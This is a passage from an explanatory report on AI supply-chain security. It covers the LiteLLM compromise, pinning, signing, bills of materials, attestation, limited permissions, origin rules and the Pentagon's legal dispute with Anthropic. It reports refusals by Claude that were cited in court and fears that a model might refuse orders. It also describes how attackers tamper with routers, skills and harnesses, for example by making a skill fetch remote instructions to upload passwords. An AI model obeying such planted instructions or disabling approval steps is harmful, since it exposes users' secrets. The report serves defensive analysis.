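2. On 10 October, the attacker used it to get a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, and later obtained the tokens of two engineers.
3. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release.
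4. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the release and the other's to approve it.

Early reports that the tokens came from log files relied on LiteLLM's first updates, parts of which the company later called inaccurate.

The signature on the release was genuine, so checking it would not have helped. Comparing the package with the public source code could have exposed the malware, because the official source for that version contained none. Help Net Security reports that the build used a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm", whose name differs from the real one by a hyphen.

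The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. This time the attack also reached the official container images, including the one labelled "latest", so users whom pinning had protected in March were at risk if they let the image update. The malware tried to read the gateway's database of stored provider keys. About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access.

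### When nobody attacks the gateway

A gateway can also expose keys through an ordinary bug. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM released fixes in August 2026. In March, the company had found that one of its logging features could record customers' API keys in plain text.

Other bugs only cost money. In July 2026, an update to LiteLLM stopped Claude Code from reusing cached parts of its prompts when using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. LiteLLM says daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the fault. The answers were still correct, so the only signs of trouble were the cache statistics and the bill.

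## What pinning, signing, attestation and limited permissions prevent

Pinning protected some LiteLLM users in March 2026, but the malicious release in October carried a genuine signature. Each measure checks one thing at one moment and doesn't stop attacks that fall outside that check.

### Pinning

To pin a model or skill, a user calculates the hash of a copy they trust, stores it where an attacker can't change it, and compares it with the hash of the current files at every load. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. A match proves that the files are the ones the user pinned, but not that they are harmless.

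Hashing a large model can take almost no extra time or quite a lot, depending on when it happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this with 140-gigabyte files, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, but hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. The files came from storage on the same machine, and the second pass would add a smaller percentage over a slow internet connection.

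Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, open-source software for running models on groups of servers, and has proposed adding such a check to it. The check would run once, when the model arrives, so another program with access to the folder could still alter the files later. KServe can also deliver a model as a container image, which operators can request by its hash. The server keeps the image for reuse, so starting another copy of the 140-gigabyte model took 12 seconds instead of 41 minutes, though the first download took twice as long.

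Tools for pinning skills arrived in 2026. In April, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a command, "gh skill", that records a hash of a skill's folder and can lock the skill to one version. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, if the user doesn't name a version, the command installs the latest release, or the current state of the repository if there is no release. OpenClaw's *CLI* describes a similar command for ClawHub that won't overwrite a pinned skill even when the user tries to force an update. In both tools, updates skip pinned skills. Pinning keeps out new versions from the author, but it is weaker than comparing hashes at every load, which would also catch malware that altered the copy on the user's disk.

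A stored hash does nothing unless the software compares it with the files. Versions of OpenClaw up to 2026.4.1 could install plug-ins from ClawHub without enforcing this check, according to OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026). OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.4.8. The coding agents in the Plugin4Shell attack also left out a comparison.

Pinning does not protect against changes to instructions that an agent fetches from a web address. Suppose a skill for filing expenses contains the line "Read the current steps at expenses.example/steps.txt and follow them". The hash covers that sentence but not the page it points to. The site's owner can replace the page with instructions to upload the user's passwords, and every file in the skill's folder will still match its hash. Moltbook's skill has this weakness because it tells agents to fetch new instructions from Moltbook's website. Any skill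 whose script installs the latest version of a package has it too.

GitHub says that authors can make a release impossible to change, and that users who pin such a release are "fully protected" if someone takes over the repository. This protection covers the files in the release but not anything the skill fetches while running. If the skill fetches a web page, a cautious user can copy the page into the skill's folder before pinning the skill, or block the agent from contacting the site.

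### Signing

A pin can't tell a user whether the first copy was genuine. A signature can help, because it ties files to whoever holds a particular key or account. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard way to sign models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a scheme that works roughly as follows:

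1. The publisher's software hashes each file in the model's folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature as a separate file.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the software also records the signature in a public log.
5. The recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

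Step 4 is optional because publishers can also sign with ordinary keys or company certificates. With Sigstore, a publisher logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived signing key to steal. Publishers can search the log for signatures that somebody else made in their name.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and metadata. The paper's attack altered those unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole bundle would have prevented it.

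A valid signature proves who signed the files, but not that the model is accurate, unbiased or safe. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the resulting model in good faith. PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature from "EleuterAI", which would have satisfied anyone who didn't notice the missing "h". An attacker who controls the storage can also offer an old, faulty version with its genuine signature. Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the model's name and version as well as the signer. His design also treats a missing signature as a failure, because someone who can replace a model can usually delete the signature beside it.

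Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue and marks them with a badge. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face scans models for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed secrets before labelling them "Safe", but this label doesn't tie the file to a publisher. Kliukovkin writes that even when a model is signed, operators have to set up signature checks by hand when they download it to run.

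NVIDIA uses the same format for skills, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns that signing doesn't prove a skill safe. The company scans and reviews each skill, then signs the exact folder it will publish. NVIDIA describes the signing as an experiment in its announcement of the programme. The example command in that announcement makes the checker ignore unsigned files, so someone could add a script to a signed skill's folder and the check would still pass. The documentation recommends strict checking for production use. GitHub doesn't verify the skills that its command installs, and advises users to inspect them first.

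### AI bills of materials

A signature identifies the publisher but does not show how the publisher made the model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in a system. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. The table gives some of their main fields, with entries for an invented model that summarises doctors' notes.

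| What the field records | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | name, version | name, packageVersion | ClinicNotes-8B, 2.1 |
| Who supplied it | supplier | suppliedBy | Harbour Health Software |
| Hash of the files | hashes | verifiedUsing | SHA-256: 9f2c… |
| Base model | pedigree, ancestors | descendantOf | OpenBase-8B, 1.0 |
| Training data | datasets | trainedOn | 40,000 anonymised clinic letters |
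| Known limits | technicalLimitations | limitation | Not tested on children's records |
| Licence | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense | Apache 2.0 |

If someone found a flaw in OpenBase-8B, a hospital could search its bills of materials for that name and find ClinicNotes-8B. Cursor's customers could have traced Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 in the same way if its bill had listed that model. But suppliers write these entries themselves and can leave out a base model they want to hide. Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, works with both formats, but a signature proves only who made the claims in a bill.

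Published records can leave out details that a buyer needs. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined popular models in GGUF, a format for compressed models. Many users run a 4-bit copy that a third party made from the developer's weights, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the file on their machine. The third party can sign the copy, but its signature doesn't prove that it made the copy faithfully. To check this, someone has to repeat the compression and see whether it produces exactly the same file.

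In one set of tests, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, could be rebuilt from source with identical results. None of the 198 GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to repeat the model's compression.

| What was available | Repositories, of 198 |
|---|---|
| The original weights and any calibration data used | 148 |
| The release of the compression software | 19 |
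| The full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the format, which has no field for the build environment, though authors could describe it on the model's page. The files may still be reproducible. In a trial on four repositories, the published details alone were not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files tested. After the researchers supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors.

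One compiler setting gave identical files on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Publishers would therefore give up very little by keeping better records. Those records would let a buyer catch someone who tampered with a model while compressing it, but not a developer whose original weights were malicious, because a faithful copy would be malicious too.

### Attestation

Pins and signatures are of little use when the software runs on someone else's machine, because the operator can show the user one program and run another. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs a program in a part of the computer that even the operating system can't read or change. The hardware calculates a hash of the program (the measurement) and signs a statement containing it (the attestation). The user can check the signature against the manufacturer's key and compare the measurement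 with the expected one. The user also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the attestation, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, from June 2026, applies this to routers with a prototype called AEGIS. A small program on the developer's machine checks the enclave and sends the prompt only if the check passes. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where the code passes the request to the provider and returns the answer without changing either. The operator's ordinary software still chooses the account and handles billing, but it can't read the conversation. The list of permitted destinations is part of the measured program, so the operator can't redirect a prompt elsewhere.

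The researchers tried four attacks a malicious router could make: changing commands, swapping package names, acting only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them.

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, and each new session took another 12 milliseconds to set up. A call to a model takes about a second, so few users would notice the delay.

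An attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to read the program and check that it does only what it should. The researchers kept AEGIS's trusted code to 851 lines to make that practical. They planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Faults that someone had tried to hide would probably be harder to find.

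The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Researchers have previously reconstructed text from the lengths of the pieces in a streamed answer, and a router operator can see the traffic needed to try this. AEGIS doesn't disguise those lengths. It also assumes that the provider is honest and that nobody has broken the hardware's protection.

Companies including OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala already offer attested gateways. The researchers object that these gateways run larger programs, which are harder to audit, and let users check the enclave only after sending the prompt. They were comparing the products with their own design, but the order does matter, because if the check fails, the user has already sent any password in the prompt.

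To detect model substitution, the enclave has to run the model itself and include a hash of the weights in its attestation. The buyer could then confirm which checkpoint was answering without statistical tests. Even the developer of a closed model could publish such a hash without revealing the weights. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, some services let users verify the whole serving system, but users have to choose from the models those services host. The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still require a great deal of computation for large models, while enclaves require less but need particular hardware.

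### Signed responses

A provider could protect tool calls from routers more simply by signing each response. The harness would check the signature with the provider's public key and reject any command that a router had changed. The signature would have to cover the request as well as the response. Otherwise, a router could change the request and pass along a genuine response to the altered version.

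Streaming also complicates signing, because an agent may start acting on a tool call before the response has finished, and a signature at the end of the response can arrive too late. The harness would have to wait for the signature before acting, or the provider would have to authenticate each piece of the response.

No provider signed its tool calls when Liu, Shou and colleagues tested routers in 2026. OpenGradient's gateway signs hashes of the responses it relays, but that signature proves only what the gateway sent. A provider's signature would prove that the provider sent the response, but not which model generated it.

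### Limited permissions

A component can pass all the checks described so far and still do harm later. Limiting what it can do reduces the damage. If QuickNotes, the fictional note-taking skill, could read only one folder and had no network access, its author would not receive the developer's keys, whatever instructions the skill contained.

Such tight limits suit a note-taking skill better than a coding agent, which must read source code, run programs and download packages. A sandbox may also cover only some tools; the one in Codex excludes MCP servers. In NVIDIA's *agent skill trust pipeline*, reviewers are asked to confirm that a skill declares its use of the network, shell and files, and that its purpose justifies each one. These declarations help reviewers, but they protect users only if the harness or operating system enforces them.

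A network allow-list stops a skill from sending data to any server not on the list, but not from misusing a permitted service, as the malicious email skill did. The policy gate that Liu, Shou and colleagues tested against malicious routers had the same weakness, because an attacker could bypass it through an approved site.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the master key that LiteLLM exposed in May 2026 had expired after 30 days, the attacker could not have used it in October. If the Amazon credentials stolen in that attack had lasted only an hour, they too would have expired by the time the attacker was testing them. However, software has to keep renewing short-lived credentials, and malware that is still running can steal each replacement.

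Human approval can stop a harmful command if the user recognises it. But if an agent makes 200 tool calls and each takes five seconds to read, approving them all takes about 17 minutes. People may respond by switching approval off, as it was in most of the Codex sessions that reached the decoy routers. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files, publishing code or sending messages, would interrupt the user less, but only the sandbox would restrict the other actions.

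These limits work best when something other than the harness enforces them. The malicious Amazon Q release tried to start the assistant with its approval step disabled, and anyone who alters a harness can do the same. Operating system restrictions and cloud account permissions are harder to override. The tampered Claude Code extension for Cursor failed to open remote access on most machines because one step needed administrator rights.

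### Which measures help with which failures

These controls protect least against planted facts and bias. A model can match its hash, carry a valid signature and run in an attested enclave and still give false or slanted answers, so buyers have to test its answers.

| Failure | Pinning | Signing | AI bill of materials | Attestation | Limited permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted model | Detects it in a download, not at an endpoint | Detects it in a download, not at an endpoint | States which model the buyer should have | Detects it if the measurement covers the weights | No help |
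| Tampered file | Detects changes made after pinning | Detects changes made after signing | Helps only if it lists a correct hash | Detects it if the measurement covers the file | Limits damage from any code in the file |
| Planted fact | Detects it only if added after pinning | Detects it only if added after signing | May point to a suspect base model or dataset | No help if the fact was in the original weights | No help with false answers |
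| Bias | Keeps the weights the same but doesn't remove the bias | No help | May point to a base model with the same bias | No help | No help with slanted answers |
| Malicious skill | Blocks later changes to its files, but not text fetched from the web | Exposes altered copies, but not a malicious author | May list risky dependencies | No help | Limits what it can read, change and send |
| Altered harness | Keeps out a bad update until the user moves the pin | Detects it unless the attacker can sign releases | May list a compromised package | Helps only if the harness runs in an enclave | Limits damage if the operating system enforces the limits |
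| Malicious router | No help | Would detect changed answers if providers signed them | No help | Prevents reading and changes, but not leaks through size and timing | Blocks some altered commands, but doesn't hide the prompt |

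## Laws and procurement rules on the origin of models

Suppliers can leave the base model out of a bill of materials if nothing requires them to name it. A few laws now require some disclosure, and governments restrict which models their own departments may buy.

### What the EU AI Act makes developers disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, a provider has had to give those companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum:

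- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable-use policy
- its release date, design, number of weights and licence
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the software and instructions a company needs to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

The provider must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and keep a fuller technical file, described in Annex XI, for regulators.

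Annex XII of the EU AI Act has no entry for a base model or for a hash of the weights. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap with a documentation form that has a field for the models from which a new one was made. The Act also exempts many open models from the duties in Annexes XI and XII. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence and published weights and design, and it must not pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models.

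Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Compressing a model also takes little computing power, so a third party who uploads a 4-bit copy normally does not have to give its users documentation under Article 53.

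Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare case that seems to exceed the threshold. If the Cursor vice president's figure is right, the extra training used about nine times that amount. Cursor would then be a provider in the EU, though its duties would cover only its own changes. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act, but they don't bind the courts.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to punish breaches of Article 53. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

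Article 53 doesn't cover skills or harnesses. A harness and a model together can form an "AI system" under other parts of the Act, and the main duties then depend on what the system does. A supplier of components for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to agree in writing to share technical information. Those duties don't apply yet, and they exempt most tools published under open-source licences, which would include many skills.

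The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on software security, applies more directly to commercial harnesses. Since September 2026, makers of software sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also keep a list of at least the main packages in each product. This law, too, would normally not cover someone who shares a skill for free.

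### US rules on bias in purchased models

US federal rules focus more on a model's answers than on its origin. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who heads the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models.

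The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors have to measure political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

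The rules cover language models that federal agencies buy. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists exemptions for models under free, open-source licences and for models that a contractor uses only incidentally in its own administration. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert lists the memorandum as in force since that date, and it will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director acts.

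Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because small changes in wording can alter a political bias score, and a vendor can choose the questions. The word "intentionally" also limits the neutrality principle. Many of the biases found in testing probably came from training data, so a developer could truthfully say that nobody put them there on purpose.

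### Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Rules on Chinese models are based on the models' origin. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These bans mainly keep the company's app off official phones and computers, and have less effect on the use of DeepSeek's open weights on an American company's servers.

Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems the DeepSeek app and other AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI in Pentagon work, and allows waivers for purposes such as research. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would place similar limits on all federal agencies' use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

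Any rule that covers models "developed by" a named company leaves it unclear whether models derived from that company's models are also covered. For example, an American product fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights has two developers, and a purchasing officer can't tell from the product's name that DeepSeek was one of them.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the contract dispute that led to the designation. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

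On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business.

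The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
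| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

#### The reasons and Anthropic's reply

Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's terms gave it an "operational veto". He cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press and said it had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Michael also said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for an exception to its restrictions. If so, the Pentagon had a practical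 objection, because a commander may not have time to call a supplier.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. Each new version had to pass tests by the Pentagon and its contractors before deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated surveillance by AI when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

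The government then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It relied more on the danger that a future version could arrive with harmful changes.

#### Two rulings on the same facts

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She saw no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The day after the designation was dated, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which she found hard to reconcile with his warnings. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, but said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

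In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted such training as "manipulating" the product, whatever the supplier's motive. On this reading, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse an order in combat.

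In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her objection has some force. The leading commercial models are all trained to refuse some requests, so if such training is manipulation, most of their makers could meet the definition. Even then, the law requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

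The two rulings don't formally conflict. The appeals court decided that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) observes that the court did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 does.

The evidence of refusals is weaker than the appeals court's summary suggests. According to Lin's order, refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the national security version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the majority's worry about training doesn't depend on that incident. Anthropic couldn't have used its contract to stop a model the Pentagon was already running, but it could have trained the next one to refuse more. Tests before deployment would probably reveal a broad refusal but might miss one that appears only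 in rare circumstances.

#### The position in November 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026) supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

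On 18 November, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny a rehearing in Anthropic's suit, saying that the case raised no broad legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

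Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they need to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### How this differs from a tampered component

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM secretly changed the product so that it no longer did what its maker intended. Nobody has shown that Claude was altered in this way. The Pentagon got the model that Anthropic had offered, under restrictions written into the contract. Checking hashes, signatures and attestation would have revealed nothing wrong, because the files were genuine.

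The remedies differ too. A company that installs a poisoned package can go back to a clean version, but the Pentagon had no such option with Claude. It had to accept the terms, negotiate new ones or change supplier.

Michael's explanation fits this description. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic was a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and some of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

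Their concern is valid for any buyer who depends on a supplier. But neither court found that Claude contained malicious code, which readers could easily assume from seeing "supply-chain risk" in the news.

### Whether country of origin should count

Supporters of restrictions on Chinese models argue that testing can't remove the risk of control by a foreign state. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A developer under orders from Beijing could plant a backdoor that a buyer's tests would be unlikely to trigger. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act, arguing that government systems should not depend on AI from adversary countries.

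The argument is strongest for DeepSeek's own app and API, because the company stores users' data in China, and weaker for weights on a buyer's own machine. The weights can't send data anywhere unless the surrounding software gives them a connection, and a Chinese government order can't change a copy someone has already downloaded.

Microsoft treats DeepSeek's app differently from its open weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees may not use the app, yet the company offers DeepSeek-R1 on its own cloud after safety testing. Those who favor judging open weights by tests can also point to the large differences that tests have found between Chinese models. The US government's evaluators found one easy to hijack and another fairly resistant, but a ban based on origin would treat them the same.

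Opponents also suspect that security rules serve trade policy. In February 2025, China's foreign ministry responded to foreign bans on DeepSeek by accusing governments of politicising trade and technology. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but American policy does link trade and security. A July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. A government with that goal would gain from a ban even if the banned model were harmless. That is a reason to ask for evidence about the particular model, though the security argument may still be right.

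Neither testing nor origin rules work well alone. Testing can miss a hidden trigger, and an origin rule fails if the seller doesn't name the base model. Cursor, for example, didn't name Composer 2's at launch. Running a model without network access reduces the risk of espionage, but it doesn't stop the model from giving slanted answers or writing insecure code.

The Anthropic case also suggests that American models can raise the same concerns as Chinese ones. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a developer's training can create a national security risk even if the developer has no access to the model afterwards. Hegseth had also threatened to use American law to force Anthropic to supply a model without its usual restrictions. A buyer in Europe or Asia who worries about a foreign government's power over a developer could therefore object to an American model on the same grounds.
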